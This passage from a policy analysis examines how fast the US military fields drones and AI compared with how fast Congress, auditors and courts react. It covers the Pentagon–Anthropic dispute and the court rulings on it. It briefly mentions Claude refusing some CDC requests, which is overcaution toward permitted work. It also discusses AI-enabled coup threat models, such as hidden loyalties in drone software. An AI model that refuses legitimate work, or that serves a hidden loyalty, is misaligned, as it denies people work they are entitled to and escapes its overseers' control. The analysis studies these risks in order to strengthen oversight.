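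Senate appropriators' bill would move nearly $69 billion that the administration requested as one-time money into regular yearly funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Congress could then question each program every year and cut any that worried it.

Hegseth's plan to let officials move money within a portfolio has a similar drawback. Suppose an official has $2 billion for surveillance aircraft and moves $50 million from a delayed sensor to facial recognition software. The military might get the software two years sooner, but Congress would have approved only the overall portfolio, not the software itself.

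Cost data matter much more to taxpayers than to people worried about coercion, because an auditor checking a drone maker's invoices would notice a strange order from a domestic unit only by luck. In *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*, Liang (2025) reports that the Pentagon wants to apply strict cost-accounting rules to fewer contracts and expects competition to control cost and quality instead. The Pentagon told programs to keep competing suppliers at least until initial production, but service officials can waive that rule. The Sentinel nuclear missile shows the risk to the budget, since it had only one bidder left by 2019 and later overran its 2020 cost estimate by 81 percent.

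A protest can bring a deal into public view, as Oracle's did in 2018. Courts have not settled when they can hear a losing company's protest of an other-transaction agreement. In February 2025 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims decided that he could hear Raytheon's case over an agreement with Northrop Grumman for a missile interceptor, but the court's other judges don't have to follow him. Protests can add years to a program. They are also a poor defense against coercion, because a losing bidder wants the contract and has little reason to object to what the product is for.

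The gaps GAO found in the records of other-transaction agreements are more serious. A congressional aide couldn't have relied on those records to list every surveillance tool that had gone from prototype to production. Consortia add to the problem. Liang describes a consortium that the Navy used in August 2025 for prototype awards on a nuclear-capable cruise missile. Four of the five winners were traditional contractors, although Congress expanded other-transaction agreements largely to attract newcomers.

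The Pentagon's legal review of weapons would probably not cover most surveillance programs. Pentagon lawyers check whether new weapons comply with the law of war, whichever acquisition route the program takes. A program that matches phone records to faces isn't a weapon, so it may never get that review.

Secrecy weakens several of these checks. Members of Congress with the right access can ask about classified drones such as DAWG's, but reporters can't, and citizens can hardly sue over an undisclosed system.

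### The cut to the test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to judge their own weapons. The services' test agencies run the trials, and the director's staff review the plans for the most important programs, watch the trials and report to the defense secretary and Congress. A major program normally can't enter full-rate production until the director has reported on it.

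In late May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

The services still test their weapons, but the order left fewer people outside the services to notice when a test is too easy. It may not save much time, because a smaller test office doesn't fix immature technology, late funding or production problems. Programs could even slow down if the remaining staff take longer to review each plan.

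An operational test of a drone swarm would show how many operators it needs and how well it identifies people in a crowded street, both of which a legislator worried about coercion would want to know. But an ordinary test wouldn't show whose orders the swarm follows when orders conflict, or whether someone had hidden a loyalty in its software. Restoring the office to its old size would therefore recover only part of the protection that people concerned about AI coups want.

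### What the directive on autonomous weapons requires

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

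Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions. Operators need training and controls they can understand, and lawyers must review the weapon. For most new autonomous weapons, a group of senior officials must also approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems don't need this senior review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected and those that defend a base or ship from incoming fire under human supervision. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

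The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. But the directive is department policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. The Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of it. Since December 2023, the law has required the secretary to tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days. A later law requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports go to the committees, so the public may learn of a change much later.

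The directive covers only weapons, which leaves a large gap in oversight. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. They distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support, software that analyzes information or recommends actions to people. One of their examples is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that says it has collected 10 billion images and has offered its services to Ukraine. A government could use such a tool to identify everyone at a protest, and the directive wouldn't apply. Maven is also mostly outside the senior review as long as a person chooses the targets.

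### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, tried to set limits of its own. American defense and intelligence agencies have used its Claude models since 2024, and in the fall of 2025 the company began discussing with the Pentagon whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts of what followed.

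The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also said AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The Pentagon held that the military, not its suppliers, should decide how it uses their software within the law. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

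Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The act lets the government direct companies to serve national defense.

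Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the formal designation on 3 March, and the department soon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. It also canceled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

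Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, that its terms went beyond what the law requires, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also objected to an Anthropic executive questioning the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Judge Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection. Michael later added that in December Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

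That last complaint is partly justified, because a commander can't reasonably wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other. The courts also reached opposite final decisions. The fullest account of the appeals court's opinion is in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

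| | Judge Lin, Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Supply chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a system, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon excluded a company that refused an essential term |
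| Right to be heard | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | The need for speed justified a hearing afterward |

The difference between the laws explains part of the conflict. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin pointed out that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government also later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. She thought neither was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority deferred more to the department on national security and accepted that the contract term was the reason for the designation.

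The courts also emphasized different facts about the technology. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and by then the government had retreated from its claims about a back door. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using AI that is "trapped in amber". Both points are correct, because a supplier has no control over a deployed model but a great deal over later versions, which the military will probably want.

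Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at intentional, deceptive subversion, and thought it didn't cover a company that openly enforced its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association, agrees with her. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says the ruling could make the law a tool for coercing suppliers. CCIA represents technology companies and supported Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in the outcome.

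On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive. For now, the second designation stands, although Lin has set aside the first.

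### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved, and that the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On that schedule, the move would take about seven months from Trump's order and end a few weeks after the 180-day deadline, which fell at the start of September.

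These figures come from an official who had pushed for the decision, and "90 percent" could refer to systems, users or something else. Seven months is still plausible, because the replacements were finished commercial products and several companies wanted the business. Michael also said users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either.

Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it, because that company might fall behind. Using several suppliers is sensible for that reason, and Davidson and colleagues also recommend it as protection against a coup. But it also makes each supplier less able to restrain the military. Anthropic had the most leverage when it was the only supplier on classified networks, and a company that is one of four has much less.

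### Whether a supplier should be a check

Anthropic's limits were weak in practice even before the Pentagon rejected them, because they existed only in a contract. The company couldn't enforce them technically or see what military users typed, so it would have learned of a violation only from a contractor, a leak or the department itself. When one of its executives asked about an operation, Michael took the question to mean that the company might cut off its software.

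Limits that a company trains into a model would be stronger than a contract alone. A model that refused to help build lists of dissidents would be harder to misuse. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the department tests new versions before it accepts them, so it could find the refusals and buy from someone else. Effective limits would also strengthen the military's argument that it can't rely on the product.

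Many people who dislike the Pentagon's tactics would still not want a company to control how the military uses its AI. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a group friendly to the administration, argues that a supplier of essential AI shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and a company that can block surveillance of Americans could also block a defensive operation its leaders disliked. Some of the coup scenarios also involve an AI company's own executives.

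It seems fair for a company to refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, as long as it says so in advance. Lin and Thayer both accept that a company can decline the government's business and that the government can choose another supplier. A continuing veto over operations is much harder to defend. The dispute was mostly about limits stated in advance, apart from the contested offer of exceptions by telephone. The government went well beyond choosing another supplier when it told every defense contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic.

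That punishment may matter more than the loss of one supplier's terms. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat too. If other companies reach the same conclusion, few will ask for limits on how the military uses their AI. Those limits would then come from the law and from policies such as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change itself.

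The refusal could have added at most seven months to the time buffer by delaying a forbidden use, and less if another approved model was already available. The publicity may have added more. Suppose Congress and the courts would otherwise have taken two years to notice that the Pentagon wanted AI with no limits beyond the law, and the dispute cut this to six months. That would add 18 months to the buffer. However, the public learned only what the Pentagon wanted permission to do. Nothing in the court's account shows that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

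### Keeping the checks without the wait

The leading companies GAO studied are fast partly because they often test early designs with users. A military program that worked this way would give overseers more evidence, and sooner, than one that held a single large test after ten years.

The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested the security of each new version of Claude before the department approved it for operations. They also gave it realistic tasks and compared its answers with those of people and a baseline model. Anthropic didn't run or supervise these evaluations. Testing each new version makes more sense for AI than a single approval at the start.

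Frequent updates can also outpace testing. Liang gives the example of the Ground-Based Interceptor, a missile-defense weapon that the Pentagon improved in stages. The force now includes several combinations of boosters and kill vehicles, each with a different test record. A drone unit could have the same problem if it was using the sixth version of its software and testers had approved only the first. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute told Breaking Defense that putting speed first means accepting higher costs, lower performance or both.

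Some oversight adds almost no delay. A program that needs congressional approval has to wait for it, but a program that only requires the department to notify Congress can go ahead the same day. The department could send the defense committees a short notice whenever it gave a new AI tool to more than, say, 1,000 people, listing the tool's purpose, its data sources and the units using it. This wouldn't stop a determined president, but it would let Congress learn of new tools sooner without slowing their fielding. Reformers who care mainly about speed have little reason to oppose such notices, except where the information would help an enemy.

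Some delay is worth accepting for armed systems that replace soldiers or police, because a mistake could be hard to reverse. Independent testers and Congress need time to act before these systems reach a unit, so a notice on the day they arrive would be too late.

### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

The yearly defense authorization bill is the most likely place for Congress to write such rules. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026 after heated debates over the Iran war, Pentagon acquisition and other subjects, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed a bill, but the Senate's version had not moved beyond committee. The two chambers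 must agree on one text before it can become law, so any AI provision in either version could still change or disappear.

A requirement to report AI incidents, if the final act includes one, would work well with fast buying because it applies once a system is in use, so it wouldn't delay the purchase, and it would cover software that changes every month. Testers could also learn from a failure in one unit before it happened in another.

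How much an incident-reporting law would do against coercion depends on what counts as an incident. The word usually means an accident or malfunction, such as a drone attacking the wrong vehicle. A program that finds every organizer of a peaceful protest has worked as its users intended, so nobody would have to report it. To catch this, the law would have to require reports on certain uses as well as failures, above all when the military uses AI against people inside the United States. It would also need a reporting deadline and an inspector outside the chain of command who could check whether the reports were complete.

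## Whether faster fielding outruns Congress, the courts and the public

Congress, auditors, courts and voters can take up to about two years to respond to something the government is doing. That is soon enough to act before most new ships and aircraft are fielded, but much too late for an AI model that the Pentagon adds to a network it already runs, with cheap drones somewhere in between.

### Lags and reaction times

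Congress writes many of its rules for the military into the annual defense bill, which can move fairly fast when members are alarmed. In early June 2020, federal officers policed protests in Washington without visible names or badges. Seven months later, on 1 January 2021, Congress enacted a defense bill requiring such officers to identify themselves, overriding a veto that President Trump had issued for other reasons. But a problem discovered just after the committees finish their drafts may have to wait about 18 months for the next year's bill.

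GAO takes about as long. Its audit of the Defense Innovation Unit appeared 18 months after the unit announced its new strategy, and its comparison of the services' reform plans came 13 months after Hegseth's overhaul began. An audit can inform the other checks, but GAO can't order anyone to stop.

Voters have to wait for an election to respond to a new capability. If one had become public in December 2026, their first chance would have been in November 2028, and the new Congress would have taken office in January 2029, 25 months after the disclosure. The longest possible wait is about 26 months for a new Congress and about 50 for a new president. Lawsuits vary most in length. One over troops in Los Angeles took more than 16 months to produce a full appeals ruling.

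The table shows the lag on each route minus these slow reaction times, in months. A positive number means the check would respond before fielding if someone noticed the capability on the first day.

| Route | Lag | Defense bill (18) | GAO audit (18) | Lawsuit (16) | New Congress (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major program, average | 144 | +126 | +126 | +128 | +118 |
| Middle tier, official limit | 60 | +42 | +42 | +44 | +34 |
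| Replicator, "hundreds" delivered | 22 | +4 | +4 | +6 | −4 |
| Replicator, first deliveries | 9 | −9 | −9 | −7 | −17 |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | 7 | −11 | −11 | −9 | −19 |
| New model, official target | 1 | −17 | −17 | −15 | −25 |

The time buffer is what remains of these margins after subtracting the time it takes to notice a new system. If Congress learned about Replicator's drones six months late, for example, its four-month margin would become a two-month shortfall. The figures for major programs also overstate the buffer, because GAO starts counting when a program begins, often years before the technology works.

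These checks can sometimes work much faster. A defense bill that took seven months, as in 2020, would pass two months before Replicator's first deliveries. But if the target for fielding were one month, nothing Congress normally does would be fast enough.

### How quickly courts acted on the National Guard

President Trump's use of the National Guard in American cities is the best recent evidence of how quickly courts act. The Guard is a part-time force that governors normally command. In June 2025 Trump took control of California's Guard against the governor's wishes and sent troops to Los Angeles, where people were protesting immigration raids. He then sent, or tried to send, troops to several other cities.

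Most of the dates below come from the *Backgrounder* by States United, which represented former military leaders who opposed the Washington deployment. The Portland dates come from the Oregon Department of Justice's *Unlawful Federalization of National Guard Troops*.

| City | Suit filed | First order against the deployment | First main appeals ruling | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
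| Los Angeles | 9 June 2025 | 12 June (3 days) | 19 June: deployment continues | Troops left on 15 December; appeals court ruled against Trump on 23 October 2026 |
| Washington | 4 September 2025 | 20 November (77 days) | 17 December: deployment continues | Appeal heard on 14 October 2026 |
| Portland | 28 September 2025 | 4 October (6 days) | 20 October: one of two orders lifted, then restored in part | Final trial ruling on 7 November; government's appeals ended on 17 February 2026 |
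| Chicago | 6 October 2025 | 9 October (3 days) | 16 October: deployment stays blocked | Supreme Court kept the block on 23 December |
| Memphis | 17 October 2025 | 17 November (31 days) | None listed; the appeal paused the order | Troops allowed to stay during the appeal |

In three of the five cities, a judge ruled against the deployment within six days of the lawsuit. But such an order protects people only if it takes effect, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the Los Angeles order at once. A week later, its ruling in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) let the deployment continue. Some troops stayed for six more months, although the administration cut the original 4,000 to about 300, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*.

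By the time the same court ruled that Trump had probably acted illegally, the troops had been gone for ten months. Somin (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* that the decision therefore had little immediate effect. The panel was divided and upheld only a preliminary injunction, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. After 501 days, California still had no final judgment on the original call-up.

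In Chicago, by contrast, the administration had to wait, because the National Guard deployment stayed blocked during the 67 days the Supreme Court took to answer its emergency request. The administration lost 6–3, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025).

In Washington, the delay has favored the administration. The appeals court suspended the order against the National Guard deployment, and by July 2026 the administration had extended the mission to the end of Trump's term, according to ABC News' *National Guard deployment to DC will last through Trump's term* (2026). At the October hearing, more than a year after the troops arrived, the judges began by asking whether a president's power to deploy them had any limits (Arab News' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026)).

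So the time buffer depends most on whether a deployment may continue during the appeal. Courts can decide that in days or weeks, and in 2025 their decisions varied from place to place.

These cases were also fairly easy to bring because the president announced the deployments and most of the people suing were state or city officials with their own lawyers. Someone who suspects secret surveillance would find it much harder to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a wiretapping law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their calls.

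The National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records illustrates how long it can take the public to notice a secret program. A secret court approved the collection in May 2006. The public learned of it seven years later, in June 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, though some members of Congress had known earlier. Congress passed a law to end it two years after the leak, in June 2015.

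### Two illustrations

Both of these examples are invented, but most of the numbers are close to ones that Pentagon programs, Congress or the courts have produced.

Suppose that in January 2027 a company demonstrates an armed robot that can clear a street. The Army buys it through the middle tier, and the first units have it five years later. Congress sees the program in the budget request of February 2028, 13 months after the demonstration. Its first attempt to ban the robot from domestic use fails, so the ban takes 30 months instead of 18.

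buffer = 60 − (13 + 30) = 17 months

The ban arrives in time. A second failed attempt would reduce the buffer to five months, and a third would make it negative.

Suppose a contractor writes software that matches photographs of protesters to names and phone records. The military takes a month to add it to a platform that thousands of its staff already use. A reporter finds out a year after the software first worked, and four months later a court blocks it with an order that survives appeal.

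buffer = 1 − (12 + 4) = −15 months

Faster court rulings wouldn't help much here. If a judge had blocked the software on the day the story appeared, the buffer would still have been minus 11 months. If the software had stayed secret as long as the phone-records program did, the buffer would have been minus 87 months. For software, disclosure rules could therefore add more to the buffer than quicker lawsuits or slower buying.

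### What the law lets soldiers do at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Soldiers can generally protect a federal building, but they can't arrest suspects for the police. In September 2025, after a three-day trial, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the troops in Los Angeles had broken this law. The appeals court suspended his order two days later.

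The act has large gaps. It doesn't apply to civilian agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement, or to Guard troops under a governor's command. In August 2025 seven governors sent more than 1,300 such troops to Washington at Trump's request. The president also commands Washington's own Guard directly, because the city isn't part of a state.

Trump relied on section 12406 of Title 10 to take control of the National Guard in California, Oregon and Illinois. The law allows this in case of invasion or rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce federal law. In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court's majority decided that "regular forces" probably means the regular military. A president would then need other legal authority to use soldiers for law enforcement before he could call up the Guard on this ground, which makes section 12406 hard to use.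 Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump’s National Guard Occupation of Chicago* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's warning that the ruling might lead presidents to send regular troops instead.

The main authority for sending regular troops is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws dating back to 1792. A president can use it when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The president can also use it without the state's consent when unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when violence deprives people of their rights and the state can't or won't protect them. The president must first order the people involved to disperse, but doesn't need a vote in Congress, and the act sets no time limit.

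Presidents have used the Insurrection Act for good purposes, as when Dwight Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock in 1957 to protect Black students entering a white school. But its wording is vague. In *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, Goitein (2022) calls the president's power under it broad, though "not a blank check".

How quickly a court could stop an abuse of the Insurrection Act would depend heavily on how far judges defer to the president's account of the facts. *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History* (Braver 2026) criticizes the Ninth Circuit for promising to be "highly deferential" in the Guard cases and argues that the history of these laws weighs against such deference. *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (Braver and Desai 2026) argues that Congress meant even that trigger to have substantial limits. If courts agree, a governor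 might get an order within days, as in Chicago, but if they defer, the troops could stay as long as the president wants.

Congress could settle much of this in advance. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026) proposes replacing the present laws with a single statute that has enforceable limits and judicial review. That would let the courts respond faster without delaying any weapons. But a president who wanted to keep more discretion could veto it.

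Elections need separate protection because voters can't act as a check if soldiers intimidate them at the polls. Federal law restricts sending troops to polling places, and Orpett (2026) argues in *The Insurrection Act Is No Exception to the Troops-at-Polls Ban* that a president can't avoid this restriction by invoking the Insurrection Act.

### Whether equipment for a war abroad could coerce people at home

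Much of what the Pentagon buys to deter China, such as submarines, would be nearly useless for controlling Americans. The concern is equipment that can find people, move crowds, or do the work of people who might refuse orders. This includes surveillance drones that can fly for many hours, software that links faces to phones and records, small drones that can threaten or injure a crowd, and robots that can hold a street, if good ones can be built.

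The number of troops a government needs depends on what it is trying to do. In June 2025 Trump sent or called up about 4,700 Guard members and Marines for Los Angeles, a city of about 3.9 million, or 1.2 for every 1,000 residents. They supported immigration agents and guarded federal property but didn't control the city. A rule of thumb from studies of occupations, associated with the RAND analyst James Quinlivan, is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 people. That would mean about 78,000 for Los Angeles and 6.8 million for the whole country, about five times the size of the active-duty military.

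A government would need about 5.5 million robots to make up that difference if each replaced one soldier, or 1.8 million if each did the work of three because it never slept. The Pentagon's most ambitious round of drone buying aims for 150,000 small attack drones, which can't hold ground or take prisoners. Nobody could buy even 1.8 million robots quickly or in secret.

Seizing a capital might take far fewer machines. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups when other forces did not intervene. Replacing three battalions of 700 soldiers one for one would take about 2,100 machines, close to the number of drones promised under Replicator. A government might need only software and some cooperative police officers to frighten a few hundred journalists or organizers.

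Judge Breyer's order listed the kinds of police work that troops in California could not do, and the list is a useful guide to what machines could take over. Drones and software could do much of the patrolling, traffic control and evidence collection. Arrests and searches still almost always need people. A government also needs drivers, guards, cooks and clerks after the arrests, and technicians to keep the drones flying.

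These people could refuse, as soldiers can, but AI might make refusal less likely by hiding the purpose of the work. An officer who receives one name and one address may not know that software chose the name from a list of people at a protest.

### Ways around Pentagon procurement

A government that wanted to coerce people soon would probably use one of several quicker options instead of starting a new weapon program. Most of these options have already been used for other purposes.

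The military could use equipment it already owns. In June 2020 the Air National Guard flew RC-26B surveillance planes over protests in several cities. The Air Force's inspector general later found that the planes' cameras couldn't pick out the features of individual people. Better cameras, or software that matched the images to phone locations, could remove that limit without a new aircraft.

The Department of Homeland Security flew a Predator drone over protests in Minneapolis on 29 May 2020, four days after a police officer there killed George Floyd, and used Predators again over Los Angeles in June 2025. The department received its first drone of this type in 2005, about two years before the Air Force declared its own armed version operational. A civilian agency can therefore get a military technology before the military has finished introducing it.

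Homeland Security can also buy AI directly. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave Palantir, which also makes Maven, about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system that helps choose people for deportation and track them. The prototype was due about five months later, by late September. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that immigration agents had an app, Mobile Fortify, that could identify people from a photograph taken on a phone. Agents use such tools lawfully in many cases, and courts can stop some of the unlawful uses. But neither slow procurement at the Pentagon nor the Posse Comitatus Act delays immigration agents' use of these tools.

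Money is also less of an obstacle at Homeland Security. The reconciliation law of July 2025 gave the department more than $160 billion on top of its regular budget. The department has also been able to use other-transaction agreements since Congress created the department in 2002.

The Pentagon gives surplus equipment to local police under a program that Congress made permanent in 1996. By mid-2014 police had received more than 400 of the armored trucks that the military had urgently bought for the Iraq war and begun sending there in 2007. Barack Obama restricted the program in 2015, Trump lifted the restrictions in 2017, Joe Biden brought some back in 2022, and in April 2025 Trump ordered an increase in transfers. Controls have sometimes been poor. In 2017 GAO investigators invented a law enforcement agency and obtained more than 100 items worth about $1.2 million. Surplus equipment is usually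 old, however, so the program is a slow way to spread new AI.

A president can also declare an emergency, as Trump did on 15 February 2019 to pay for a border wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. His administration later took $3.6 billion from military construction funds. Both chambers voted within a month to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House couldn't override him. An appeals court ruled against the transfer in October 2020, but work on the wall continued until Biden halted it on 20 January 2021, 23 months after the declaration.

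The money paid for a wall, and the law Trump used for the transfer covers only military construction, so he couldn't have bought drones with it. But the case shows how the checks work against a president determined to go ahead. Congress reacted within weeks but lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to stop him, and it took an election to do so.

### Which lag counts

The Pentagon's 12-year average acquisition time offers no protection if a government can get what it needs from Homeland Security in five months. The speed of GenAI.mil's adoption isn't necessarily a cause for alarm, because giving a million users a chatbot that summarizes policy doesn't give a president a new way to break up a protest.

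A better method is to list everything a particular kind of coercion requires, find the quickest route to each item, and then take the longest of those times:

fielding lag = the longest wait among the necessary items, using the quickest route to each

Suppose a government wants to arrest 500 protest organizers. It already owns drones to watch them and can add identification software within a month, but it also needs officers to make the arrests. If the officers obey, the fielding lag is one month. If they refuse, the government has to wait for machines that can make arrests, which might take five years or more. The lag therefore depends more on whether the officers obey than on how fast the government can sign contracts.

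By the same test, office software could be dangerous if it does work that clerks would have refused to do, such as preparing detention orders. A program that drafts travel forms gives the government nothing it was missing. Davidson and colleagues warn that loyal AI inside a government could greatly help with surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents even if the military never used it.

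This method works less well for a slow takeover. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how Venezuela went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state as its leaders removed one check after another. If AI helped with each step, there might be no single fielding date to measure, and the courts and legislature would weaken during the period being measured. They could then take much longer to react than a measurement from 2025 would suggest.

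### Signs that the buffer is shrinking

Outsiders can follow some of the things that would shorten the buffer, even though much of the Pentagon's work on drones is secret.

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | Sign of a shrinking buffer |
|---|---|---|
| People needed for each armed drone | Usually one pilot for a small attack drone | An ordinary unit in which one person directs dozens |
| Military AI inside the United States | The Pentagon is giving Maven to the National Guard Bureau | Guard units using it with data on Americans |
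| Drone money | Senators want more of it in the regular budget | Another large sum without a list of programs |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | The 2023 directive appears to be in force | A waiver or rewrite that drops senior review |
| Court orders during appeals | Deployments stayed blocked in Portland and Chicago, but not in Los Angeles or Washington | Appeals courts routinely letting deployments continue |

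The number of people per drone probably deserves the most attention, because new software could reduce it without another visible purchase. An exercise in which one operator reliably directed 50 armed drones would be a stronger warning than another large order.

The table leaves out the time it takes for a new use of AI to become public, because nobody can know that until afterward. Investigators could measure it for past cases by comparing the date an agency first used a tool with the date Congress or the press found out. If that gap grew from six months to two years, the buffer would shrink by 18 months even if the Pentagon's purchases took as long as before.
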